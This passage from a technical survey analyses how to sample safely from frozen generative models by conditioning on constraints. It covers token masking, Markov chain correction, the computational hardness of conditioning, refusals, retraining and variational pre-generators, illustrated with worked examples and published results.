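of the correct one in total variation, where h̄ is the average completion probability over the tokens that the rule still allows. In the example with A and B, h̄ is 0.099, so errors of up to 0.01 could change the next-token distribution by up to 11%. When Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a language model, for short strings of balanced brackets, the completion probability at the start was only about 10⁻⁷. The estimates would have to be more accurate than that for the bound to say anything.

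Trial continuations also take a lot of computation. In a test with a toy model, eight continuations per candidate token reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018 but required 86 model evaluations for each position in the text. A learned estimate of h, covered in the section on variational approximation, replaces these trials with a single prediction.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Most software for structured output uses token masking instead. At each step, it gives zero probability to every token that would make a valid text impossible, then rescales the rest. This only requires knowing whether h is zero, which is easy to check for many grammars.

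Masking can greatly reduce the number of tokens we have to generate. In an example from Botta and colleagues, the model flips D fair coins and the only valid output is all zeros. For D = 20, rejection sampling generates about 21 million tokens on average. If we instead check after every token whether a valid completion exists, and redraw the token if not, we generate only 40 on average.

However, masking does not sample from the conditioned distribution. In the example with A and B, both first tokens have some safe completions, so masking leaves A at 90% instead of reducing it to 9%. It blocks tokens only later, when a text that began with A is about to become unsafe. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with five random bits, where the rule allows 00000 and every string that begins with 1. All 17 valid strings should be equally likely, but masking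 produces 00000 half the time, because once the first bit is 0, the rest must be 0 too.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive a general formula for the distortion. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total. Let w(x) be the product of these totals along a text x. Masking then produces a valid text x with probability

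p(x) / w(x),

while conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, p(S). Masking therefore inflates the texts that pass through points where the model wanted to write something forbidden. Its KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(1/w(x)). If masking acts only once in the example, right after the first token, w is 0.01 for texts that begin with A and 0.9 for texts that begin with B. The divergence is then about 4.16, compared with the unavoidable minimum of 2.31.

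Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step matches the conditioned one only if h is the same for every allowed token. If it isn't, the KL divergence between the masked and conditioned next-token distributions is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. For A and B, this bound is log 90, or about 4.5, and the actual divergence is 1.84.

If the rule is a grammar, masking always produces valid texts, so the distortion only reduces fidelity. With an imperfect safety checker, the distortion can also make unsafe outputs more common. Suppose a service keeps the first token and redraws only the rest until the checker accepts, and the checker passes 5% of unsafe texts and 98% of safe ones. After A, 99% of completions are unsafe, so most of those that pass the checker are unsafe too. Overall, about 75% of the accepted texts are unsafe. If the service redraws the whole text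 each time, as in ordinary rejection sampling, 32% of the accepted texts are unsafe.

### How large the distortion is in practice

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) shows how masking can promote an output to which the model gives almost no probability. A programmer wants to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's most likely completion is the function matrix_rank, which this version no longer has. The second most likely is the correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank. Masking allows the text to begin with "matrix", because other functions begin that way, and the model starts with it about 60% of the time. Masking then forbids "rank", to which the model gives more than 99% at that point. The result is usually matrix_power, an unrelated function whose probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%. Removing the forbidden function and rescaling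 the probabilities of the remaining candidates would instead lower the probability of starting with "matrix" to 0.55%.

The measured distance between masking and true conditioning varies widely. For balanced brackets of length up to 16 and depth up to 3, Nie and colleagues found a total variation distance of 0.996 with Qwen3-8B, close to the maximum of 1. For sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON outputs, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. Özgü and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for logical expressions and found KL divergences from 0.006 to 0.52, with an average of 0.16. Their method probably understates the distortion because it compares the two distributions only on valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the unmasked model. It would miss probability that masking gives to texts like matrix_power.

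The distortion can also make answers worse. Li and colleagues tested whether models could find 419 functions that have longer names in the newer version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, always choosing the most probable token, gave the right name 7% of the time without masking and 18% with it. Backtracking, which revises earlier tokens when masking removes most of the probability, raised this to 55%. The gains were much smaller on general programming problems. The same model solved 64% of the HumanEval benchmark, translated into TypeScript, with masking and 69% with backtracking.

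Reddy and colleagues reduce the distortion by letting the model write a free-form draft before the structured answer. The draft makes the required format more likely, so masking removes less probability. On grade-school math problems with answers in JSON, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. However, the answers come from a different distribution, because the model conditions on the draft as well as the question.

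### Correcting masked texts with a Markov chain

In June 2025, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues showed how to turn masked texts into samples from the conditioned distribution. Their algorithm is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some output and repeatedly proposes random changes, accepting only some of them. The starting text comes from masking. Each step cuts the current text x at a random point and regenerates the rest with masking, which gives a proposal y. The algorithm then replaces x with y with probability

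min( 1, p(y)·q(x|y) / ( p(x)·q(y|x) ) ),

where q(y|x) is the probability of proposing y from x. The conditioned probabilities of x and y both contain the factor 1/p(S), which cancels, so the algorithm never has to compute p(S). Every text along the way is valid. The distribution converges to the conditioned one as long as there is always some chance of regenerating the whole text.

The simplest version always regenerates the whole text. The formula for masking then gives an acceptance probability of min(1, w(y)/w(x)). In the example with A and B, the algorithm accepts every proposed move from A to B but only about 1.1% of those from B to A. The probability of A falls from 90% at the start to 34% after ten steps and just under 10% after 40.

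The number of steps this version needs is roughly the largest w(x) of any valid text divided by p(S), times a factor that depends on the accuracy required. In the example that ratio is about 9, so the chain is no faster than rejection sampling, which takes about ten draws and is exact. The chain helps most when w is small for every valid text, for example when the rule requires a line that the model rarely writes, such as the timeout setting in the SQLite test scripts from the section on rejection sampling.

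Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested three versions with Llama-3.1-8B on 36 tasks, mostly writing short logical or string expressions. After ten steps, the version that always starts over had a KL divergence from the base model 5.1 times lower than masking did. The divergence was 2.1 times lower than with masking when the cut was equally likely to fall anywhere, and 2.4 times lower when cuts favored places where the model was uncertain. These divergences also include the unavoidable −log p(S), so the ratios don't directly measure how much closer the samples came to the conditioned distribution.

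The researchers also used the generated texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many variations of its inputs. Starting from 100 masked scripts, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code within an hour. With scripts from ten steps of the Markov chain, it reached 33.7%. For a library that reads XML files, the figures were 10.7% and 12.8%. The version that reached the most branches had the worst KL divergence of the three, so closeness to the conditioned distribution didn't fully explain the results. The experiments covered one language model and two programs.

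The chain has to run again for every new text. In a small comparison by Özgü and colleagues, the chain took between 2.4 and 20 times as long per valid text as a correction computed in advance. The chain also needs a mask that keeps every proposal valid, which a grammar provides but a classifier that evaluates only finished texts doesn't.

### When the estimate of h is slightly wrong

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can accumulate when we take the obvious approach of putting an estimate of h into the reweighting rule. In its example, the model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a text is valid if it contains no c. The estimate is exact, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a. With ε = 0.1, the sampler writes a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is barely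 noticeable in a short text, but the total variation distance from the conditioned distribution grows to about 0.19 after 100 letters and 0.55 after 1,000.

They correct this with a Markov chain that can delete tokens as well as add them. From a partial text s, the chain adds the token v with weight p(v|s)·ĥ(sv) and deletes the last token with weight ĥ(s), where ĥ is the estimate. At each step, it leaves the text unchanged with probability one half.

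This works because the chain is a random walk on a tree of partial texts. If we multiply the weights at s by the probability that the model writes s, the connection between s and sv has weight p(sv)·ĥ(sv) in both directions. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished text x has only one connection, with weight p(x)·ĥ(x). If an exact checker sets ĥ to 1 for safe finished texts and 0 for unsafe ones, the walk visits finished texts exactly in proportion to their probability under the model conditioned on safety, even if ĥ is wrong on partial texts.

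Those errors affect only the speed of the walk. If ĥ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of steps grows like (1 + ε)⁴·H², where H is the length of the text in tokens. An estimate that is off by a factor of two therefore slows the walk by only a constant factor, but a text of 1,000 tokens could take millions of steps. In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished text, which can bias the result. In a test with a learned estimate and a small language model that wrote Python test cases, this shortened walk reduced the error in the distribution of lengths by about a quarter compared with simple reweighting, although the uncertainty was large.

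This guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness results. An estimate within a constant factor of h is zero exactly when h is zero, so it shows whether a safe completion exists. For the model built from a formula, computing such an estimate would already solve 3-SAT.

### Models with a bounded state

Conditioning is easy if predicting the next token and checking the rule both require only a limited amount of information about the text so far. In a Markov model, for example, the next token might depend only on the previous one. Many rules can also be checked with limited information. To check that a text never contains a banned phrase, we only have to track how much of the phrase the latest tokens match.

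The completion probability h then depends only on the model's state, the rule's state and the number of tokens left. We can compute it by filling in a table backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left, h is 1 if the rule accepts and 0 otherwise, and each earlier entry is the average of the entries one token later. The table then provides the values of h needed for exact reweighting. Pachet and Roy point out that modern language models have no such bounded state, because the next token can depend on the entire text so far. In the model built from a formula, the token after the random bits depends on all n of them, so the table would need up to 2^n entries. Even for a model that uses only the last few tokens, each additional token of context multiplies the table's size by the vocabulary size, which is often 50,000 or more.

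Exact conditioning of an ordinary language model is still feasible when the valid texts are few enough to list. We can compute the probability of each one and add up the probabilities of those that begin with a given partial text. Nie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B for sets of up to 2,000 JSON texts, and the distance from the conditioned distribution fell to zero, apart from rounding errors. The same approach works if a safety rule forbids only a short list of finished texts, since h(s) is then 1 minus the probability of continuing from s to one of them. But a ban on every text that contains a certain sentence covers far too many texts to list.

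## Does hardness rule out a safety constraint at inference time?

The hardness results for flows, diffusion models and language models suggest a pessimistic argument about frozen models:

1. A safety requirement is an event, and imposing it on a model means sampling from the model conditioned on that event.
2. Conditioning is intractable in general.
3. Deployed models and safety requirements can resemble the hard instances.
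4. Therefore, no efficient procedure can impose safety on a frozen model.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Premise 2 means that no single efficient algorithm works for every model and every event, but an efficient algorithm might still work for a particular provider's model and rule. Premise 3 only makes it possible that this provider faces a hard case. At most, the premises show that no efficient procedure works for some combinations of frozen model and safety requirement. Even that depends on premise 1, which is false if we only want safety.

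### A refusal is always safe

A wrapper that ignores the model and always returns "I can't help with that" never produces an unsafe output and takes almost no compute. It satisfies the safety constraint (feasibility) but doesn't preserve the base model's relative probabilities among safe answers (fidelity), which conditioning also requires. Hardness can therefore only limit what a provider wants beyond safety, such as useful answers, or safe answers in the base model's proportions.

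If a refusal doesn't count as an answer, finding even one acceptable output can be NP-hard. In an example from Botta and colleagues, a string of coin flips must select numbers that add up to a given sum. They point out that many tasks of this kind don't need fidelity, because someone who wants a proof or a working program needs only one.

If a refusal does count as safe, the difficulty of faithful sampling depends on how often the base model refuses. Suppose a language model refuses with probability r and otherwise writes a random assignment of 100 variables. An output is safe if it is a refusal or satisfies a given formula. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes it with probability about 2^(−100).

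- If r = 0.01, rejection sampling takes about 100 draws and gives the conditioned distribution exactly. But all except about one in 10^28 of its outputs are refusals.
- If r = 2^(−100), the refusal and the satisfying assignment are equally likely after conditioning. A faithful sampler would have to find the assignment half the time, so an efficient one would solve 3-SAT.

A chatbot with refusal training is closer to the first case. Conditioning it on safety is easy, but on a prompt like this the result is nearly the same as a stock refusal.

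Sampling safe outputs with the right frequencies can be hard even when many safe outputs are easy to find. Suppose a model flips a fair coin for each of n chemicals to decide whether to include it in a shipment, and some pairs must not travel together. An empty shipment or a single chemical is always safe. Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, proved that if a chemical can conflict with up to six others, no efficient algorithm samples safe shipments (independent sets, in graph theory) with nearly the right frequencies, unless NP = RP. Efficient algorithms exist when each chemical has at most five conflicts.

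Hardness also depends on the probability with which the model includes each chemical. With up to six conflicts per chemical, sampling becomes hard once that probability exceeds about 43%. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) shows that the change is abrupt. Even if we allow a total variation error of 1/10, sampling is hard when the probability is above the threshold by only n^(−1/2+δ), for any fixed δ between 0 and 1/2, and this gap shrinks toward zero as n grows. Finding the largest safe shipment, which might be the most useful one, is NP-hard even with only three conflicts per chemical.

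In real language models, too, satisfying a constraint does not guarantee fidelity. A model can avoid the letter "e" by never choosing a token that contains it. Rohatgi and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences of 32 tokens. Their backtracking sampler followed the same rule but produced sentences that were more coherent and had higher probability under the base model.

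### Hard conditions are rare events

The hardness proofs for sampling all condition on events with extremely small probability. This is unavoidable if a fast checker exists, because rejection sampling is efficient for more likely events. If a condition holds for 1% of the base model's outputs, rejection sampling needs only 100 draws on average, however complicated the model and the rule are. Premise 2 therefore doesn't apply to ordinary requests, where nearly every output is safe, provided that the checker is accurate.

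Softening the rule doesn't remove the cost of rarity. With a penalty c on unsafe outputs, rejection sampling accepts unsafe draws with probability e^(−c), so the expected number of draws is

1 / ( p(S) + p(U)·e^(−c) ),

which is never more than e^c or 1/p(S), whichever is smaller. With c = 5, this is at most 148 draws, even if only one output in a billion is safe. But in that case the accepted outputs are still almost all unsafe, by odds of about 7 million to one. Getting the unsafe share down to 1% requires c ≈ 25, and then the expected number of draws is almost a billion, about the same as for hard conditioning.

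Sampling faithfully from the conditioned model is also less valuable when safe outputs are rare, because conditioning can magnify the model's errors. In *Posterior sampling via Langevin dynamics based on generative priors*, Purohit, Repasky and colleagues (2024) prove that if the model is within total variation distance ε of the true data distribution, the two are within 2κε of each other after conditioning, where κ is a condition number. For a yes-or-no rule, κ is 1 divided by the probability of a safe output under the true distribution.

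With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.002 if 99% of outputs are safe. If only one in a thousand outputs is safe, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because the distance never exceeds 1. All of the model's errors could lie among the safe outputs. So when safe outputs are rare enough to make faithful sampling hard, the proportions among safe outputs that faithful sampling would preserve may be mostly the model's mistakes.

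### Prompts that make safe outputs rare

A hostile user will look for prompts that make p(S) small. Published tests suggest that this is harder than the theory assumes. In OpenAI's image test, even prompts for sexual content produced a safe image about a tenth of the time. At that rate, getting a safe image would take about ten draws on average. But the rate is averaged over prompts, and some prompts may have had almost no safe outputs.

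Answers that are both safe and useful can be much rarer than answers that are only safe. Some requests have no safe and useful answer, so refusing is right. Others have one that the base model almost never gives. For example, a chemist might ask how to dispose of a dangerous compound, and the model might nearly always explain how to make it instead. Rejection sampling would then use up its draws and return a refusal.

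If the provider has an exact checker and refuses when no draw passes within its sampling limit, hardness leads to unnecessary refusals but never to unsafe outputs. The safety risk comes only from returning an output that hasn't passed an accurate check, which can happen because the checker is wrong or because the provider replaces rejection sampling with a faster approximation and returns its output unchecked.

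### Do the hard cases occur?

Worst-case hardness would matter little if the hard cases never occurred. Xun and colleagues call the distribution that Gupta and colleagues built from one-way functions "bizarre" and expect real images to be much better behaved.

But only the model in that construction is contrived. The result is average-case over observations, so a user of such a model wouldn't have to search for a hard observation. The result for flows is worst-case in both the model and the observation, but users can choose observations. Whether hard cases occur therefore depends mainly on the model.

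One-way functions can appear in a language model's ordinary text. A model that can multiply can write two large primes followed by their product, and conditioning on the product then requires factoring it. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a related example in which a model has to write a number before its prime factors.

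More ordinary requests may also be hard. Pachet and Roy link the hardness of conditioning to a familiar failure, in which a language model asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables writes one that is off by a syllable. This is weak evidence, since the model might have miscounted.

These examples are all tasks that users might set. A ban on intimate images or bomb instructions doesn't require the output to match a particular number, and none of the hardness proofs uses such a ban. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for these kinds of tasks but has little support for safety rules on their own.

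The proofs also depend on unproved assumptions, one of which has turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and a formal version of the result exists in Lean, a computer proof checker. The exponential bounds in the section on flows, both for conditional sampling and for deciding which outputs a ReLU network can produce, depended on this hypothesis, so they no longer follow.

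The new algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict the NP-hardness results or the result that posterior sampling for diffusion models takes more than polynomial time if one-way functions exist. The stronger, exponential bound for diffusion models assumes a one-way function that takes exponential time to invert. The new algorithm rules out such functions if their circuits grow only in proportion to the input length, but functions with larger circuits may still take exponential time to invert.

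In practice nothing changes. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same week. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### A safety rule and a task together

A thought experiment separates the difficulty of safety from the difficulty of the task. The model outputs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of n bits and f is a one-way function. The safety rule is that the first bit of s is 0, and the task is to produce an output with f(s) = z for a given z.

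The rule alone is easy to impose. Half of all outputs satisfy it, so rejection sampling takes two draws on average. We could also set the first bit to 0, draw the others at random and compute f(s). This method would work just as well if the rule required the first 100 bits to be 0, although the base model satisfies that rule only once in 10^30 draws. So when a fast checker exists, a rule is hard to impose only if the base model rarely satisfies it, but some rarely satisfied rules are still easy to impose.

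The task alone is hard, because it means inverting f.

Satisfying the rule and the task together is also hard. Suppose an efficient algorithm could produce an output that satisfies both whenever one exists. We draw a random s, compute z = f(s), and ask the algorithm for an input to f that starts with 0 and gives z. Half the time s starts with 0, so such an input exists and the algorithm finds one. It would therefore invert f at least half the time, which no efficient algorithm can do if f is one-way.

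The safety rule contributes almost nothing to this difficulty. If we had an efficient sampler for the task alone, we could draw from it until the first bit was 0. This takes 1/p(S | y) draws on average, where p(S | y) is the probability that an output is safe given that it accomplishes the task y. Similarly, when repainting part of a photograph, a provider with a good sampler for images that match the visible pixels needs few extra draws to enforce a safety rule, unless nearly all of those images are unsafe.

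The share p(S | y) can be zero, and it may be infeasible to tell when it is. Suppose f is one-to-one, so each z has exactly one matching s. With a small modification, any one-way function has a bit of information about s that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(s) noticeably better than chance. If the safety rule depends on this bit, half of all outputs are safe, and a finished output is easy to check. But given only z, we can't efficiently tell whether a safe way to accomplish the task exists.

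Conditions that are easy to satisfy one at a time can also be hard to satisfy together. Suppose the bits of f(s) behave like independent coin flips. Matching one bit of z takes two draws on average, but matching 128 takes about 3·10^38. A long list of safety rules could have the same problem, but not if violations are rare, because the probability of breaking at least one rule is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each. If each of 100 rules is broken in one out of 10,000 outputs, at least 99% of outputs satisfy them all.

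### Would retraining help?

The hardness comes from the target distribution, so it remains even if the provider trains a new model instead of freezing the old one. Suppose the new model takes z as its prompt and samples accurately from outputs with f(s) = z. We could then invert f by computing z from a random s and prompting the model with z. If f is one-way, no efficient training procedure can produce such a model. If f also resists inversion by every network of polynomial size, no such model exists, however long the training takes.

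Retraining could succeed for a single fixed z, because someone could find the answer once and the new model could store it. Retraining could also succeed if the provider had extra information about f. Some functions have a trapdoor, a secret that makes them easy to invert. For example, anyone who knows the prime factors used to build an RSA key can decrypt messages that others can't. A model with the trapdoor in its weights could perform the task for every z.

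The order in which a model writes can matter as much as its training. Arnon and colleagues study generating the reversed pair, (f(s), s), without any condition. A left-to-right model has to write f(s) first and then find a matching s using only the text so far. They prove that no efficient model can do this accurately, even if its designer has full knowledge of the target distribution and can train it in any way. The task becomes easy if the model writes s first.

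Private memory helps too, since a model could choose s in a hidden draft and then write f(s) followed by s. Arnon and colleagues show that a small memory isn't enough, because a model without memory can imitate one with k bits of memory with an overhead of roughly 2^k. None of this helps when the user chooses z, because the model then can't pick s first.

Examples of correct outputs may not help either, as Risteski and Vuong (2026) prove in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*. They consider sampling from Ising models, the distributions that result from conditioning fair coin flips on a noisy measurement. The learner receives the model's exact parameters and many correct samples, and may construct any efficient sampler.

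Each Ising model encodes the verification step of a digital signature scheme, so that a typical sample contains a message and a valid signature for it. Generating a new typical sample would mean forging a signature for a message outside the training data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, efficient learners can almost never do this, so every efficient learner almost always either repeats signed messages from its training data or produces samples that the target distribution almost never produces. Risteski and Vuong call these failures memorization and hallucination. Their hard examples exist for every eigenvalue gap above 1, the threshold for which the section on diffusion models gave only weaker evidence.

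Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs with high rewards, often with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, training with this penalty has the same target as soft conditioning at inference time, the tilted distribution, so the same hardness applies.

Training also has to find the rare good outputs. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a lower bound for algorithms that don't know the rewards in advance and use the model only by sampling from it. Up to constant factors, such an algorithm needs at least min(C, e^(R/λ)) samples, where C is the coverage coefficient (the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any output), R is the maximum reward, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty.

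This bound holds even if the algorithm can also sample from retrained versions of the model. For a penalty on unsafe outputs, the coverage coefficient equals the expected number of draws in the rejection sampler described earlier. Foster and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, changes to training alone can't match the efficiency of a method that adds computation at inference time.

Retraining helps in practice because it targets a different distribution from the conditioned one. Suppose only one in a billion of the base model's answers to the chemist is safe and useful. A provider can have experts write good answers to similar questions and train the model on them. The new model may then give safe advice that the base model would almost never have given, with relative probabilities unrelated to the base model's. Its fidelity to the conditioned distribution is poor, but the chemist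 gets a good answer. Fine-tuning still leaves some probability on unsafe text, so the provider also needs to check the outputs.

Pachet and Roy describe a similar choice in systems that fill gaps in text or music. Some developers train a separate model for the task, which avoids conditioning the original model but doesn't reproduce its conditioned distribution. A wrapper around a frozen model can also aim at a different distribution, for example by returning a stock refusal, but retraining can produce new answers to prompts nobody anticipated.

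### Which cases are hard

In the table below, safe outputs count as common if the provider can feasibly make about 1/p(S) draws for the prompt. Safety counts as checkable if a fast and accurate checker exists. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, so their impossibility result applies only when harm is not easy to determine. Wherever a refusal appears in the table, it is assumed to be an acceptable output.

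| Safe outputs | Safety checkable? | Fidelity required? | What an efficient procedure can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Yes | Rejection sampling gives the conditioned distribution |
| Common | Yes | No | Rejection sampling, or any known safe output |
| Common | No | Yes | An unfiltered draw is within p(U) of the conditioned distribution in total variation, but is unsafe with probability p(U) |
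| Common | No | No | A refusal is safe; an unfiltered draw is unsafe with probability p(U) |
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Hard in general, but easy for some models and rules, such as a Markov model with a banned phrase |
| Rare | Yes | No | A refusal is safe; finding a safe output that also does the task can be NP-hard |
| Rare | No | Yes | Hard in general, and the provider can't tell whether a sample is safe |
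| Rare | No | No | A refusal is safe; the provider can't verify any other answer |

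## Variational approximation of the conditioned distribution

Rejection sampling and Markov chains repeat their whole search for every output. A variational approximation does most of the computation in advance, during training. We pick a family of fast samplers, such as flows or language models, and train one to come as close as possible to the conditioned distribution. Training changes only the new sampler's weights, so the base model stays frozen.

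Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, point out that if the variational family doesn't contain the target distribution, no amount of computation will make the approximation exact, whereas a Markov chain eventually converges to the target. The approximation is often too narrow and therefore overconfident. They proposed normalizing flows as the family because flows can represent complicated distributions, including those with several separate clusters.

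The fit also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose we fit a single bell curve q, the sampler, to the earlier one-dimensional model p, which has equal clusters at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. KL(q‖p) averages over the sampler's outputs, so it barely penalizes q for missing part of the target p. Minimizing it gives a curve that covers one cluster and misses the other, at a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. KL(p‖q) averages over the target's outputs and penalizes such omissions heavily. Minimizing it gives a wide curve centered at zero, which puts 26% of its outputs between −0.7 and 0.7, where p puts only 3%. Statisticians call KL(q‖p) mode-seeking and KL(p‖q) mass-covering. Mode-seeking training is usually easier because it needs samples only from q, not from the target.

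### A second flow in front of the first

Whang and colleagues apply this idea to a frozen flow f, which turns bell-curve noise z into an image x = f(z). They train a second flow, the pre-generator, to reshape the noise before f receives it. To generate an image, we draw fresh noise, pass it through the pre-generator to get z, and compute f(z).

Let y* be the observation, such as the visible pixels, and let A be the function that computes the corresponding measurement from a whole image. Write p_z for the original bell curve and q_z for the distribution of the reshaped noise. The pre-generator minimizes

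L = KL(q_z‖p_z) + average under q_z of ‖A(f(z)) − y*‖² / (2σ²).

The first term keeps the reshaped noise close to ordinary noise, so that f still produces natural images. The second term penalizes images that don't match the observation, and σ controls how strict the penalty is.

This loss measures the distance to the softened conditioned distribution. That distribution is proportional to p(x)·e^(−penalty), so the KL divergence of q from it equals the sum of KL(q‖p) for the finished images, the average penalty, and a constant. Because f is invertible, the divergence between images equals the divergence between noises. At each point z, f divides both noise densities by the same factor, |det J_f(z)|, which cancels from their ratio.

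Each training step draws a batch of fresh noise, computes L, and adjusts the pre-generator's weights to reduce L. The gradient has to pass through A and f, so both must be differentiable. A safety checker that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" would give no gradient, which is also why reward guidance doesn't work with it. A provider would need a checker with a smooth score.

The constant in the loss is the logarithm of the average of e^(−penalty) under the base model, which we usually don't know. A loss of 50 could therefore come from a perfect sampler for a rare observation or a poor sampler for a common one. A falling loss during training can show that the sampler is improving, but not how far it is from the target.

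### What the smoothing width trades away

Exact conditioning makes the loss infinite, because every pre-generator produces some noise that misses y*. Training then has nothing to improve.

A hard safety rule causes the same problem if unsafe images occupy any region of the output space. Every such pre-generator has positive unsafe mass, so its KL divergence from the conditioned distribution is infinite. The provider has to train with a finite penalty and accept some unsafe mass, or check the outputs afterwards. The next section gives bounds on how much unsafe mass can remain.

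To see the effect of σ, suppose the base model outputs a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution and the observation is 2. With σ = 1, the softened target is centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the observation constrains it only weakly. With σ = 0.1, it is centered at 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing σ to 0.01 makes the match almost exact but raises the penalty for missing by 0.1 from 0.5 to 50. In an image, the pre-generator then has to shrink the noise a hundredfold in the directions that affect the visible pixels and leave it unconstrained in the others, which is hard to learn.

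Whang and colleagues found that large values of σ gave images that ignored the visible pixels, and very small ones gave unnatural images. At σ = 0.01 the visible pixels hardly varied between samples, but image quality was slightly worse. Below σ = 0.0001 the match to the visible pixels stopped improving. Starting with a large σ and gradually lowering it made no appreciable difference. They recommend the largest σ that keeps the error in the observed part acceptable. Softened targets can also encode 3-SAT, so no choice of σ removes the worst-case hardness, and training must fail on some flows.

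### Tests on damaged images

The experiments tested image restoration, not safety. The pre-generator completed handwritten MNIST digits given their bottom halves, small CIFAR-10 photographs given randomly chosen color values, and CelebA-HQ portraits given their top halves. Whang and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: Langevin dynamics run on the base model's noise, a more elaborate Markov chain called PL-MCMC, and a flow that learned to produce the completed images directly, without using the frozen model.

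The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-generator | 5.15 | 45.01 | 37.24 |
| Langevin dynamics | 14.56 | 47.53 | 30.34 |
| PL-MCMC | 21.20 | too slow | too slow |
| Flow without the frozen model | 123.6 | 87.50 | 295.0 |

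Whang and colleagues say their sample quality was better than that of all the baselines, but Langevin dynamics had a better FID on portraits. The pre-generator's portraits were slightly less varied but closer to the originals, with a mean squared error of 219.7 compared with 323.5 for Langevin dynamics. The flow without the frozen model did far worse on every dataset, so most of the image quality came from the base model.

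The samples also reflected uncertainty. In one portrait, a pixel in the hidden lower half could have belonged to the neck or to the dark background, and its values across 3,200 samples formed two separate peaks. In a related test of reconstructing portraits from a few measurements, the average of 32 samples was noticeably more accurate than a single sample.

None of these measures shows how close the sampler came to the conditioned distribution, and they would be nearly useless for detecting rare failures. The portrait test used 2,400 completions, eight for each of 300 images. If one completion in a thousand had been unacceptable, the test would have included only two or three of them, with almost no effect on FID.

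### Amortized inference

The pre-generator works for only one observation, so every new photograph requires new training. A portrait took 70.5 seconds per sample on average. Once trained, the pre-generator drew 3,200 samples in 55 seconds, so nearly all of the 70.5 seconds must have gone into training.

Amortized inference trains one sampler for all observations. *Variational Flow Maps* (2026) describes a neural network that takes the observation as input and directly predicts the approximate distribution. In the simplest version, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each coordinate. Training minimizes the KL divergence averaged over many observations, and the computation it requires is spread over every later use.

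Whang and colleagues' amortized pre-generator took 0.046 seconds per portrait, about 1,500 times faster, but the FID rose from 37.2 to 83.1 and a measure of perceived difference from the original more than doubled. On MNIST, the time fell from 13.6 to 0.025 seconds and the FID rose from 5.15 to 8.25. Whang and colleagues call this a modest loss of quality, which describes the MNIST results better than the portrait results.

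For diffusion models, *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) likewise trains a network beforehand to replace an optimization that would otherwise run during generation.

A provider could amortize over prompts instead of photographs, but the training objective is an average, so a low value doesn't rule out a large error on the rare prompts a hostile user would look for. If the sampler is perfect on 999 of 1,000 prompts and has a KL divergence of 10 on the other, the average is only 0.01.

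### Reshaping the noise of other generators

Many image generators aren't invertible, so we can't compute the density of their outputs. *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan et al., 2025) shows that conditioning the noise still works. Let x = f(z) for any function f, and let r(x) be a nonnegative weight, such as 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones. If we draw z with density proportional to p(z)·r(f(z)), then f(z) follows the distribution proportional to p(x)·r(x). This holds because f sends each z to a single x, so weighting z by r(f(z)) weights each output x by r(x), however many values of z produce it.

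For a safety rule, we can therefore draw ordinary noise conditioned on producing a safe image, then run the frozen generator on it. The conditioned noise can be easier to sample than the conditioned images. In the two-cluster example, a generator can map negative noise to the cluster at −2 and positive noise to the one at 2. The image clusters are separated by a wide gap, but the corresponding noise regions meet at zero, so a sampler can cross between clusters in a small step.

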